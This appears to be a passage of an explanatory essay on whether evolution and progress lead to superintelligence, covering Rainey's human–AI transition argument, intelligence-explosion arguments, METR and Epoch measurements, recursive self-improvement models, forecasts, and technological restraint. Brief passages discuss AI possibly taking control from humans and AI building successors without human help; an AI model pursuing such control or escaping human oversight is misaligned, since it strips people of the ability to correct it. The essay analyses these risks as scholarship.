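Rainey, an evolutionary biologist at the Max Planck Institute in Plön, applies the individuality test to AI devices, which differ from one another but leave no offspring. If a law required everyone to carry a device and copy its contents onto a new one for each child, pairs of person and device would vary, reproduce and resemble their parents, so natural selection could act on them. The law would play the same role as the reeds in the pond. Rainey thinks such a transition is "imminently realizable", and notes that parents already hand down phones with their apps on them.

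A government could create this arrangement quickly, but selection through births would be very slow. If people with one kind of assistant raised 10% more children than everyone else, and their children always inherited it, its share would take about 96 generations, or some 2,400 years, to rise from 1% to 99%. As in the earlier model of competing societies, the odds would have to grow 9,801-fold, which takes ln 9,801 / ln 1.1 generations. The assistant would also have to stay recognisably the same throughout, whereas companies now replace their models within months or a few years. Engineers would change the assistants, and people their habits, long before selection had much effect.

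In *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026), Rainey adds two routes. In one, AI systems never reproduce but become so involved in human affairs that they change which people have children. In the other, AI systems copy themselves, evolve as separate lineages, and then form partnerships with humans.

He compares the possible result to the origin of complex cells. A bacterium joined with another microbe, lost most of its genes and became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy to a cell that the nucleus largely controls. The theory doesn't guarantee that the partner that started the process will keep control, so humans could end up in the mitochondrion's position. Rainey and the ecologist Michael Hochberg made a similar argument in 2025. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* stresses that the outcome depends on how societies govern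 AI, so the argument is a warning about what could happen rather than a forecast.

### Which tests does present AI pass?

| Question | Many-celled bodies | Language | AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a new way to pass on information? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does it reproduce? | Yes | Only through people who learn it | Mostly when people copy or retrain it |
| Does selection act on it? | Yes | Yes, loosely | Yes, mainly through people's choices |
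| Have the parts lost independent reproduction? | Yes | No | No |

AI has a good claim to pass the information test because it transfers skills in a way no earlier system did. A trained AI model is a file, and anyone who has the file can make a copy with exactly the same abilities, whereas every child has to learn arithmetic from scratch.

*Autogenic transitions in individuality* describes present language models as persisting "without independent reproduction". Their dependence on people doesn't rule out evolution, since a flu virus needs a cell's machinery to copy itself and still evolves. A bigger obstacle to calling this evolution is that a company's next model is often a new product, not a slightly altered copy of the last one. Descent is clearer among models whose files are public, because developers modify them and release the results, which other developers modify again.

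AI models undergo a form of selection, since users abandon weak models and companies imitate the features that sell. But selection works best when offspring resemble particular parents. *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* reports an objection by the philosopher Kim Sterelny, who argues that cultural traits often have no clear parent because people learn from many others at once. A language model is an extreme case because it learns from the writing of millions of people.

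*Lost independence.* In a completed transition, neither partner can reproduce without the other. AI systems need people to supply their chips and electricity, but people can still have children without AI, even if a dating site's algorithm may introduce some of the parents. AI therefore fails the individuality test, as language does.

### Has evolution been heading towards intelligence?

Even if AI passed both tests, it could still be an accident rather than evolution's goal. The French Jesuit and palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin openly believed that evolution had one. In *The Phenomenon of Man* (1955), he described human thought as the *noosphere*, a layer spreading around the planet and converging on an Omega Point, which he identified with Christ.

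Writers on the *global brain* later gave computer networks a similar role, mostly without the theology. Valentin Turchin, the father of Peter Turchin, described evolution as a series of *metasystem transitions*, in which a new level of control coordinates systems that used to be separate. The Principia Cybernetica Web, which he helped found, recommends Maynard Smith and Szathmáry's book for details of several such changes, though the book doesn't give evolution a goal.

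Milestones are also easy to choose with hindsight. *Early evolution without a tree of life* gives three lists of evolution's great steps. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry's ends with human societies. Nick Lane's includes photosynthesis and warm blood and ends with consciousness and death, while Eugene Koonin's ends with the main groups of animals. Only the complex cell is on all three. A machine mind looks like a natural next entry on Maynard Smith and Szathmáry's list, but not on Koonin's. Mills and colleagues call it a category error to treat the major transitions as steps towards human intelligence. For example, some biologists count the colonies of the Portuguese man o' war as a transition, although they have nothing to do with our origins.

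Stephen Jay Gould argued in *Full House* (1996) that the rise of complex life was a passive trend, like the one already described for societies, with the simplest possible form of life as the floor. Szathmáry agrees that this could serve as the null hypothesis. In a simple model of such a trend, each lineage starts at the floor and moves up or down one level at random at each step, except that from the floor it can only go up. The average lineage will be about 8 levels up after 100 steps and about 80 after 10,000, but many will still be near the floor, as bacteria are.

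In this model it takes four times as long to get twice as high, so progress slows down. The model can't explain the acceleration that Gillings and colleagues describe, in which language appeared 500 million years after nervous systems and writing only 100,000 years after language. But their dates have the same hindsight problem as Kurzweil's milestones. Gould's argument removes one reason to expect superintelligence but doesn't rule it out, since a random walk with a floor eventually reaches any height.

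A related objection is that intelligence like ours evolved only once, whereas image-forming eyes evolved perhaps 40 times, which suggests that such intelligence is an unlikely product of evolution. The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris replied in *Life's Solution* (2003) that separate lineages repeatedly evolve the same solutions, so something like human intelligence was very likely to evolve. Octopuses are good evidence for his view, because they use tools and solve problems even though their last common ancestor with us was probably a tiny worm.

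Mills and colleagues add reasons why a likely event might appear to have happened only once. Other lineages may have taken the same step, then died out and left no trace. The first species to fill a niche may also keep others from evolving into it, or drive out its rivals, as modern humans may have done to the Neanderthals. These explanations are plausible, but we would also see no rivals if human intelligence had been a fluke.

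We can't infer much about machines from either side's evidence. Convergence suggests that intelligence like a crow's or an octopus's is fairly easy to evolve, but it doesn't show that anything far beyond the human level is. Even if human intelligence was a fluke, engineers already have it and don't need it to evolve again.

### Merger, collective or superintelligence?

Writers on this subject often treat three different outcomes as one.

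A *merged system* is a human–machine pair or group that reproduces as a unit, as in Rainey's proposals. It need not be intelligent. A lichen is a partnership between a fungus and algae or photosynthetic bacteria, and it doesn't think. In *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, Shi (2026) replies to Rainey and Hochberg that even if humans and AI became one evolutionary individual, they would need some further organisation to become one mind. A merger also would not have to include everyone, because simpler forms usually survive a transition alongside the new ones, as *Viruses and mobile elements as drivers of evolutionary transitions* points out.

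A *smarter collective* is a society or organisation that solves problems its members can't. Companies compete, but they don't usually have offspring. Rainey suggests this could change if a company stored its routines and training methods in AI that it could copy to a new site, where the AI would recruit and train staff. Markets might then favour companies that were good at producing others like themselves. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence excludes such a company, however formidable it might be.

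Biologists also disagree about whether a collective of this kind already exists. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* describes one proposal that human groups and their cultures became higher-level units more than 500,000 years ago, and another that whole societies are gradually becoming crude organisms. The theory is a weak basis for predicting the next transition if specialists can't tell whether one has already happened.

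An *independent superintelligence* wouldn't require a transition, because a single machine that never reproduced and had no human partner could be one. Erden (2025), in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, argues for something closer to this outcome, using evolution as a source of design ideas. Erden objects that neural networks tend to lose old knowledge when engineers train them on new tasks, and that their inner workings are too tangled to understand or modify. The proposed remedy draws on evolutionary developmental biology, which studies how changes in the way embryos grow produce new kinds of body. Erden thinks this approach makes an AI-driven singularity "a grounded prospect". If so, the grounds are in engineering, because evolution may offer a good method, but somebody still has to build a machine that uses it and test whether it works.

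## Would continued progress produce superintelligence?

Some of the best-known arguments for superintelligence start from what an intelligent machine could do, rather than from the history of technology, societies or economic growth. They would therefore work just as well if history had no direction.

### Machines that design machines

The British statistician I. J. Good gave the original argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines than people can. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", and he thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century.

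But the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) points out in *The Singularity* that better designers may still make smaller and smaller improvements. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, the successor manages only a 5% improvement, and the gains keep halving. The improvements would never stop, but no machine would ever be more than about 21% more intelligent than the first. If every machine managed 10%, the fiftieth would be over 100 times as intelligent as the first. Good's argument therefore needs what Chalmers calls a *proportionality thesis*, that more intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

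Chalmers divides the route to superintelligence into three premises:

1. Before long, there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. Soon after that, there will be AI more intelligent than any human.
3. Soon after that, there will be AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. For the first premise, Chalmers argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan, should be able to produce it faster. The second premise depends on whether the method that produces human-level AI is *extendible*, meaning easy to improve. Machine learning probably is, since engineers can improve the algorithm or train for longer. Ordinary reproduction isn't, because getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children. The third premise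 rests on Good's argument, which depends on the proportionality thesis.

Each premise also contains the phrase "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a disaster, a lack of interest or deliberate prevention. Chalmers did not count everything that might prevent superintelligence as a defeater, because that would make his conclusion almost empty. Diminishing returns, for example, are not a defeater, so they would make the argument wrong.

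The clause makes the Continuation premise a condition of the conclusion, so Chalmers is arguing that superintelligence is the default, not that it is likely. He gave human-level AI a better than even chance before 2100, but said he would be surprised to see it within three decades.

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge was less cautious in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He wrote that all advances in automation offer such large economic, military or even artistic advantages that forbidding them "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He concluded that people will create superhuman intelligence if it is possible. This is Dafoe's mechanism applied to a single technology, and it works only if some competitor is always beyond the reach of the law.

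Vinge said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, so his forecast has about four years left. He also said how it could fail. If chips became too complex for engineers to automate their design, hardware would stop improving in the early 2000s. Processor clock speeds did level off around 2005, but mainly because of heat. Manufacturers put more processors on each chip instead, and total computing power kept rising.

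### Several routes

Vinge thought superhuman intelligence could come from computers, networks of computers and their users, close links between people and machines, or biological improvements to the brain. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion*, likewise argue that many routes lead to superhuman intelligence, so the failure of any one route is only weak evidence against it.

Suppose there are three routes, each with a 40% chance of success. If they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

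1 − 0.6³ ≈ 78%

Suppose there is a 30% chance of a global collapse or an effective worldwide ban, either of which would close all three routes. If the original 40% already includes this risk, each route has a 57% chance of succeeding when neither happens (0.4/0.7). The chance that at least one succeeds is then 0.7 × (1 − 0.43³), or about 64%, and adding more routes cannot raise it above 70%.

Vinge noted that three of his four routes depend largely on better computer hardware. Some routes are more advanced than others. In 2024, researchers published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has some 600,000 times as many. So forecasts of superintelligence in the next few decades depend mostly on one route, the training of large neural networks.

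### What outsiders have measured

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, measures their progress by *time horizon*. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, from August 2025. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. METR later corrected its method, which lowered some recent values by up to a fifth, but the increase since GPT-4 is still more than a hundredfold.

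METR could say only that the time horizon of the next leading model, Claude Mythos Preview, was at least 16 hours, because it considers longer measurements unreliable with its current tasks. We therefore can't tell from time horizons whether progress has sped up since the spring of 2026, which is when a feedback loop might have started to show.

The research institute Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 scored about 126, GPT-5 scored 150, and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 167. Progress sped up in 2024 and has been fairly steady since, at about 15 points a year.

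One measure doubles every few months while the other rises in a straight line. Chalmers pointed out that an argument for an explosion can succeed on one scale of intelligence and fail on another, such as a logarithmic one. The shape of a curve is therefore weak evidence for or against an explosion unless we have a reason to prefer the scale.

Both measures also leave out much of what Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires. METR's tasks are mostly in software, and people can check the answers. A machine could have a horizon of a month on such tasks and still lack the general wisdom and social skills that Bostrom included.

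### What the companies report about themselves

Outsiders have a harder time measuring whether AI speeds up AI research, so most of the evidence comes from companies that sell AI. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article about recursive self-improvement, cites Anthropic's figure that Claude writes 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before early 2025. In September 2026, Anthropic also reported, based on ratings by its own models, that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February.

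According to a chart that Willison (2026) describes, the daily cost of the median OpenAI researcher's coding agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 by late August. This spending is good evidence that researchers find the agents useful, or expect to, but it doesn't measure research output.

Output figures can also mislead. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite Anthropic's report that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. That doesn't mean they made eight times as much progress, since a good researcher may improve a program by deleting half of it.

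Self-assessments of productivity are less reliable. Researchers at Anthropic estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, while technical workers in a METR survey put their own gains from AI at 1.4 to 2 times. In a 2025 METR experiment that randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on 246 programming tasks, developers thought the tools had made them about 20% faster, but they took 19% longer with them. The tools have improved a great deal since then, but we have no comparable reason to think that people have become better at judging how much time they save.

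Anthropic also said in September 2026 that it had found no sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI. This is consistent with its figure of 26% for the share of work that Claude leads. If that work took no time and everything else took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74), well short of double. Claude also helps with the other work, so 1.35 times isn't a strict limit.

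METR has run a more direct test, based on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. People had made the training 33 times faster through 82 improvements. METR estimated that each further 1% improvement took about 16 hours of human work and cost about $2,500. It then had six AI models try to speed up the training further, with budgets of up to $10,000. The Decoder reports that they made only small contributions. But the models started from a version that people had already improved 77 or 78 times, so only difficult improvements remained.

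Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare such an agent to a robot in an orchard that quickly picks all the apples it can reach, then is little help until somebody builds a taller robot. A company that has just adopted its first agent could therefore see a burst of progress that doesn't last.

### When does a research loop speed up?

Cunningham, an economist at METR, and his co-authors ask when AI progress would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and chips stayed the same. Put in words, their condition depends on

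*G* = return to research × research gained from better AI × AI gained from better algorithms

Progress speeds up if *G* is above 1, stays at a constant rate if it is exactly 1, and fades if it is below 1.

The return to research is the percentage growth in algorithmic efficiency divided by the percentage growth in research effort. A more efficient algorithm uses less computing to train an equally capable model. Efficiency and effort have both roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1. The last term is about 6.5, meaning a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency raises a model's score on Epoch's index by about 0.065 points. *G* is therefore above 1 only if each extra point raises research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

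Nobody has measured that middle term properly. Cunningham and colleagues estimate it from the 16 points that separate Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, from Claude Opus 4.8. If researchers went from no gain to a fourfold gain over those 16 points, each point was worth about 9%, because 1.09¹⁶ is about 4. Then

*G* ≈ 1 × 0.09 × 6.5 ≈ 0.6

and the loop fades. At 15% a point, researchers would have had to become more than nine times as productive.

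This estimate leaves out computers, which research needs as well as people. Salaries' share of the cost is a rough guide to how much labour contributes. If that share is a third, making researchers four times as productive raises research output by only about 1.6 times (4^(1/3)), or 3% a point. But 9% is an average, and the gains have probably grown. If the first 8 points made researchers 1.2 times as productive and the last 8 brought the total to four times, each of the last 8 raised productivity by about 16%, just above the threshold. The estimate therefore supports the conclusion that the loop has not been strong enough on average since 2025, but it can't settle with confidence whether that was true in the last few months.

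Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a similar threshold and compares it to the reproduction number of an epidemic. Improvements multiply if each one leads to more than one equally large improvement in the next generation of AI. More money can speed up progress without raising this number, just as the arrival of many people with flu adds cases without making flu more contagious. Rapid progress alone therefore does not show that a self-sustaining loop has begun.

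Burtsev also shows that a group of companies can be above the threshold when each one alone is below it. Suppose two companies each recover 0.6 of every improvement through their own research and another 0.5 through what they learn from each other. The total is 1.1, so improvements grow. An estimate based on one company's engineers may leave out the gains from learning between companies, though Cunningham's figures for algorithmic progress cover the whole industry and might already include some of them.

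Crossing the threshold would not necessarily produce an explosion in days, because an improvement has to go into a new model before it can help with further research. If the reproduction number were 1.5 and a new model took six months, by Burtsev's formula the extra gains could double no faster than about every ten months, however many researchers a company employed. The loop could also stop once the ideas within reach of current methods ran out.

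Two of the researchers behind the paper wrote in a note for METR (2026) that they don't find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. That is a fair reading of the estimate, because its most important term is mostly guesswork.

### Computing, energy and experiments

Sceptics can accept that AI has improved quickly and still point out that companies achieved much of the improvement by increasing inputs that can't keep growing at the present rate.

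We can check this with Cunningham's figures. Training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into a model, has grown about 4.5-fold a year, and algorithmic efficiency threefold. With 6.5 index points for each unit of logarithmic growth, that gives

6.5 × (ln 4.5 + ln 3) ≈ 17 points a year

which is close to the rate Epoch observes. Of those 17 points, about 10 come from more computing. If computing stopped growing tomorrow, progress would fall to 7 points a year at first, and then further if *G* is below 1.

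Growth in computing must slow eventually. A $100 billion budget that tripled every year would pass $100 trillion, close to the world's annual output, within seven years. Energy may limit growth sooner, because the largest AI data centres now use about as much power as a big nuclear reactor produces, and power stations take years to build. Chips that do more computing per dollar and per watt can delay the slowdown, but not indefinitely. Nobody knows whether the feedback loop will strengthen before growth in these inputs slows.

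The computing needed for experiments is another limit. Only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went into final training runs, and most of the rest went into experiments. A thousand extra AI researchers would have to share the same chips. They might choose their experiments better, but economists who tried to estimate how far extra researchers can make up for a lack of computing got inconclusive results.

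Better algorithms may also not improve capability much without more computing power. Cunningham and his co-authors illustrate this with an extreme case in which capability equals *T* × min(*A*, *T*), where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is computing power. If both are 10, capability is 100. Raising *A* to 1,000 leaves it at 100, because there isn't enough computing power to use the better algorithms. The real constraint is probably less severe, but researchers have found that past algorithmic progress helped large models much more than small ones.

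Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, considers the growth assumptions behind Good's argument scientifically implausible, partly because ideas become harder to find and partly because exponential increases in hardware have often produced only linear gains in performance, as in computer chess. The second reason is subject to Chalmers's problem of scale. A chess program that gains 400 rating points goes from even odds against an opponent to about ten to one, so linear gains in rating are exponential gains in the odds of winning. The condition that *G* exceed 1 avoids this problem because changing the scale for capability changes the second and third terms in opposite directions and leaves their product the same.

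### Is AI a normal technology?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They distinguish between inventing a method, developing useful products from it, and getting people to adopt them, and they expect the later stages to take decades. Factory owners, for instance, gained little from electric motors until they rebuilt their factories around them, which took about forty years.

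Some evidence supports them. In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, which Cunningham and his co-authors cite, nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three.

But slow adoption by shops and hospitals would not stop a company from building superintelligence, because AI companies can adopt their own products immediately. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used by internal coding agents grew a hundredfold in six months. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore need their second argument, which is that people became powerful through tools and institutions while their brains stayed much the same. They reject the idea that intelligence is a single scale on which machines will overtake people, and argue that an AI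 system should be compared with people who have AI tools of their own.

This is a reasonable objection to forecasts about who will hold power, but Bostrom's definition compares machines with unaided human brains. A system that could do better science than every scientist would meet that definition in at least one field, even if a scientist with a similar system could keep up with it.

Cunningham and his co-authors describe a possibility that would partly satisfy both sides. AI might improve rapidly at *narrow* tasks with answers that are easy to check, such as mathematics and making programs run faster, and much more slowly at *broad* ones. Recent system cards, the reports that companies publish with new models, are consistent with this. Models often beat people who had between 8 and 40 hours to solve an optimisation problem, but they failed most complicated debugging tasks. Superintelligence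 requires broad abilities too, so the feedback loop, which needs only narrow ones, might not produce it unless progress on narrow tasks carries over to broad ones.

### LeCun's objection

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, said in September 2026 that large language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He thinks text is too limited a source for them to learn from. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimates that the eyes send the brain around 2 megabytes a second, or 10¹⁴ bytes in all. That is as much data as the text used to train a large model, and it includes physical events, such as a glass falling when someone pushes it off a table.

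He has also argued that models which produce one word at a time will accumulate errors. If each step has a probability *e* of going irrecoverably wrong, the chance that all *n* steps go right is (1 − *e*)^*n*. With an error rate of one in a thousand, a model would get through 1,000 steps only 37% of the time.

The formula is correct if errors are independent and permanent. But a coding agent can run its program, detect the failure and try again. If LeCun's formula applied, the increase in METR's horizon from 3.5 minutes to 12 hours would mean that fatal errors per minute of work had fallen about 200-fold in three years. Either models make far fewer errors or they recover from more of them, and either possibility undermines the argument as a prediction of where progress would stop. His point about learning from the physical world has held up better, because neither METR's tasks nor Epoch's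 index tests it much.

LeCun rejects one route to machine intelligence, but he expects systems that learn a model of the world from video and other sensory data to succeed where language models fail. If Muehlhauser and Salamon are right, his objection should lower our confidence that superintelligence will arrive soon more than our confidence that it will arrive eventually.

### What are forecasters predicting?

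Published forecasts differ by decades, and they describe different events. Metaculus, a forecasting website, has one question about "weakly general" AI and another about a stronger kind. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and *superforecasters*, people with unusually good forecasting records, about a much more demanding standard. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made a prediction about yet another event.

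| Forecaster (2026) | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July | One system that passes a conversational test and a language test, does well in school mathematics and learns an old video game | August 2028 |
| Clark, May | AI that could build its own successor without human help | 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Metaculus, July | One system that passes a harder conversational test, answers expert questions, writes programs and assembles a model car | October 2032 |
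| Superforecasters, spring | AI better than nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 |
| Experts, spring | The same | 2050 |

The last two dates are medians that assume the event happens before 2100. None of the five events amounts to superintelligence. A system could do everything in the second Metaculus question without exceeding the best human in any field. A system that outperformed nine in ten professionals in every field could still be worse than the top tenth.

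In a METR study from August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance that the growth rate of *effective compute*, which combines hardware with algorithmic efficiency, would triple by 2029, while superforecasters gave 8%.

We can't tell from past errors which way to adjust these numbers. Good's prediction failed, as did the economist Herbert Simon's 1965 prediction that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. But the Forecasting Research Institute found that recent test results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates AI progress. Clark may know more than outsiders about what AI companies can do, but his company benefits if investors agree with him.

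### From a few companies to social evolution

The evidence that machines are approaching human ability comes from perhaps a dozen companies, mostly in the United States and China, over about four years. Turchin's team had far longer records of far more societies, and still couldn't separate some of the possible causes. The claim that social evolution leads to superintelligence requires a longer record, although Good's and Chalmers's arguments don't, because they are about what machines could do.

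Even if a project built superintelligence, we wouldn't know whether technological progress generally leads to it. Language models learned from trillions of words that people had put online for other reasons, and they ran on chips that companies had developed for video games. Perhaps almost any industrial society would have ended up with something equivalent, or perhaps one with computers but no public internet would have taken another century. We can't tell which from one success, because we have no separate industrial civilisation to compare with ours.

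The way AI is funded is another reason to hesitate before crediting its progress to the logic of technology. Cunningham and his co-authors note that AI companies finance their spending largely from outside investment rather than revenue, so they depend on what investors expect future machines to do. If investors stopped expecting much more capable AI, the growth in computing that accounts for most of the points in the calculation above would slow, even though the machines themselves had not changed.

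## Can societies refuse to build it?

*Technological restraint* is a deliberate decision not to develop or use a technology that is feasible and offers an advantage. If AI development slowed because investors lost interest, that would not be restraint, because nobody would have decided to slow it. If societies can exercise restraint even when the advantage is very large, we have less reason to accept Continuation, the premise that nothing stops the process before superintelligence.

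### When does restraint work?

Barnett and colleagues think restraint works only where a technology has good, cheap substitutes or where its advantage is slow to arrive. Otherwise they expect restraint to fail, for much the same reason as in Dafoe's theory of competition. Britain, for example, banned exports of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad.

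AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, looks for counterevidence in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. The project collects cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but gave it up because of harm to others. A collection of successes can't show how often restraint succeeds. But Barnett and colleagues' rule allows no exceptions, so one clear counterexample would refute it.

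The table gives six cases. The figures for nuclear power are rough estimates from AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*.

| Technology | Advantage forgone | How long restraint held | Who enforced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | In Italy, no working reactor since 1990; in Germany, none since 2023 | Voters and governments |
| Nuclear weapons | The power to deter almost any attacker | Most countries have done without them under a treaty in force since 1970 | The United States, the Soviet Union and international inspectors |
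| Human cloning | Copies of exceptionally able people | Since 1997, when scientists announced Dolly the cloned sheep | National laws, research funders and doctors |
| Biological weapons | A cheap way to kill on a large scale | In the United States since 1969; the Soviet Union cheated | Each government polices itself |
| Strong encryption | Private messages, safe payments and software exports | Until about 2000 | The United States government |
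| Firearms in Tokugawa Japan | Better guns for use against a foreign enemy | About 250 years, until the 1850s | The shogunate |

Nuclear power fits the rule, though its substitutes were worse than their price suggests. Burning coal pollutes the air, which is presumably why the estimate includes thousands of deaths.

Encryption fits too, because it had no substitute, it was useful immediately, and anyone could copy it for free. The American government treated it as a munition and in 1993 proposed the Clipper Chip, which would have given officials a way to listen to encrypted calls. Barnett and colleagues write that the government also prosecuted developers. In the best-known case, it investigated Phil Zimmermann, who wrote the encryption program PGP, for three years but never charged him. The government dropped most of its export controls on encryption in 2000. Training an advanced AI model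 is much harder to hide than copying a program because it takes enormous data centres, but a thief could still copy a finished model.

Barnett and colleagues offer nuclear weapons as the true test of whether societies can control a technology, because nuclear weapons have no substitute. Nine countries have them. Many more could have built them but didn't, often because they could rely on an ally's weapons, which were a kind of substitute. South Africa, which had no such ally, built six bombs but had dismantled them by 1991, when it felt less threatened. This is good evidence that countries can limit how far a weapon spreads, but much weaker evidence that they could have prevented the first bomb, and preventing the first one may be what matters with superintelligence.

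Countries can secretly break an agreement that has no inspectors, as happened with biological weapons. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning them, then employed tens of thousands of people in a secret programme to make them. The United States had given up its own programme in 1969. It lost little by keeping its word, because it still had nuclear weapons.

Barnett and colleagues concede one case, human cloning, but reply that its benefits would take decades or centuries to arrive. Centuries seems too long, since a country that had cloned its best mathematicians in 1998 would have had 28-year-old researchers by 2026. But no government could have been sure in 1998 that this would work, because Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts and a clone has the mathematician's genes but not her education. Rival countries have also enforced related limits. In 2019 a Chinese court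 sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison for editing the genes of embryos that became babies.

The Japanese case fits neither of the two situations, and it shows that restraint can also work where nobody is competing. Portuguese traders brought muskets to Japan in 1543, and within a few decades Japanese armies were using thousands of them. After the Tokugawa shoguns took control of the country, they licensed the gunsmiths and ordered fewer guns. Noel Perrin's *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) made this a famous example of a society giving up a technology. Later historians think he exaggerated, because the domains kept their arsenals and villagers used guns to scare animals off their crops. Mostly, Japan stopped improving its guns. Guns had no good substitute and gave an immediate advantage in battle, but the shoguns had ended the wars at home, and no foreign power seriously threatened Japan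 until American warships arrived in 1853.

### Could the rule ever be wrong?

Drago complains that Barnett and colleagues' position is unfalsifiable, because if a feasible technology fails to appear, they can always say that its advantage can't have been decisive. He also points out that they begin with a claim about technologies in general and end with one about only decisive technologies.

One of the cases AI Impacts has investigated is close to a counterexample. In a *challenge trial*, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test whether a vaccine works. AI Impacts estimates that doing without such trials during the COVID-19 pandemic led to between $1 trillion and $10 trillion in losses and between 100,000 and a million deaths. The benefit would have come within months, and no other kind of trial was as fast. By the rule, somebody should have run one. British researchers did infect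 volunteers in 2021, but the first vaccines were already in use by then.

Barnett and colleagues can reasonably answer that their rule concerns advantages *to those who adopt* a technology. A drug company that ran a challenge trial would have received only a small part of those trillions, and all of the blame if a volunteer had died. But this answer adds a further condition to the rule, since it means restraint can work when most of the gain goes to people other than the adopter.

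We could test the rule fairly by having people rate an advantage before anyone knows how countries will respond to it. President Kennedy did something like this in 1963, when he said that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. He evidently thought the advantage was large enough to tempt them. More than sixty years later, the total is nine. So the rule correctly predicts that some countries would build nuclear weapons, but it is rather poor at predicting how many.

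### Steering instead of stopping

Drago thinks people can steer technology even if they can't stop it. Solar and wind power cost more than coal for decades, and governments subsidised them until they could compete. Renewables now supply about a third of the world's electricity, not close to half as he writes, although they make up nearly half of generating capacity. Their growth is good evidence that people can change which technology gets adopted. It also fits Barnett and colleagues' rule, because the subsidies created a substitute that makes coal easier to give up.

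His other main example is the Moon landing, which the United States paid for long before any market would have. But it did so to beat the Soviet Union, so the example shows that rivalry can change the direction of technology as well as speed it up.

Drago suggests three alternatives to AI that replaces workers: models that each serve one person, models that small groups can run on their own computers, and very capable narrow systems like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. He expects a large market for them, since people will pay for tools that keep them employable. Barnett and colleagues argue that such tools will lose to full automation because they still need a person to operate them. Someone with a vacuum cleaner can clean only one room at a time, while a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms unattended. Drago replied partly that the AI agents of 2025 were too clumsy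 to replace people, which is less true now that they can do software tasks that take a person many hours. His case is stronger where the customer wants a result, such as a new drug, and doesn't care whether a general-purpose machine produced it.

Jan Kulveit, who helped develop the scenario in which people gradually lose influence to AI, objects that the essay ignores how much humanity's ability to act together could change. He concedes that humanity isn't very coordinated now, but argues that a civilisation able to act on shared intentions could choose which technologies to develop. He expects a race between people who build tools for coordination and people who build machines that make human labour worthless.

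If better coordination takes a century and superintelligence takes twenty years, coordination will come too late. But countries don't have to agree about everything to hold back one technology. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed about very little, yet they cooperated to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons.

### Two games

Whether limited cooperation is enough depends on what each side could gain by breaking away. Suppose two rivals must each decide whether to hold back or race to build superintelligence. Each gets a payoff of 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

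| Your choice | You get, if your rival holds | You get, if your rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

Let *p* be the probability that your rival races. Holding is worth 3(1 − *p*) on average, and racing is worth 2(1 − *p*) + *p*, which is 2 − *p*. Holding is better when

3 − 3*p* > 2 − *p*, or *p* < ½

This is a *stag hunt*, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a deer only if none of them runs off after a hare. Neither side wants a race, but each will race if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do so.

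Suppose the payoff for racing alone is 4 instead of 2, so that it beats holding together. Racing is then worth 4 − 3*p*, which is 1 more than holding, whatever *p* is. This is the *prisoner's dilemma*, in which both sides race and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by holding.

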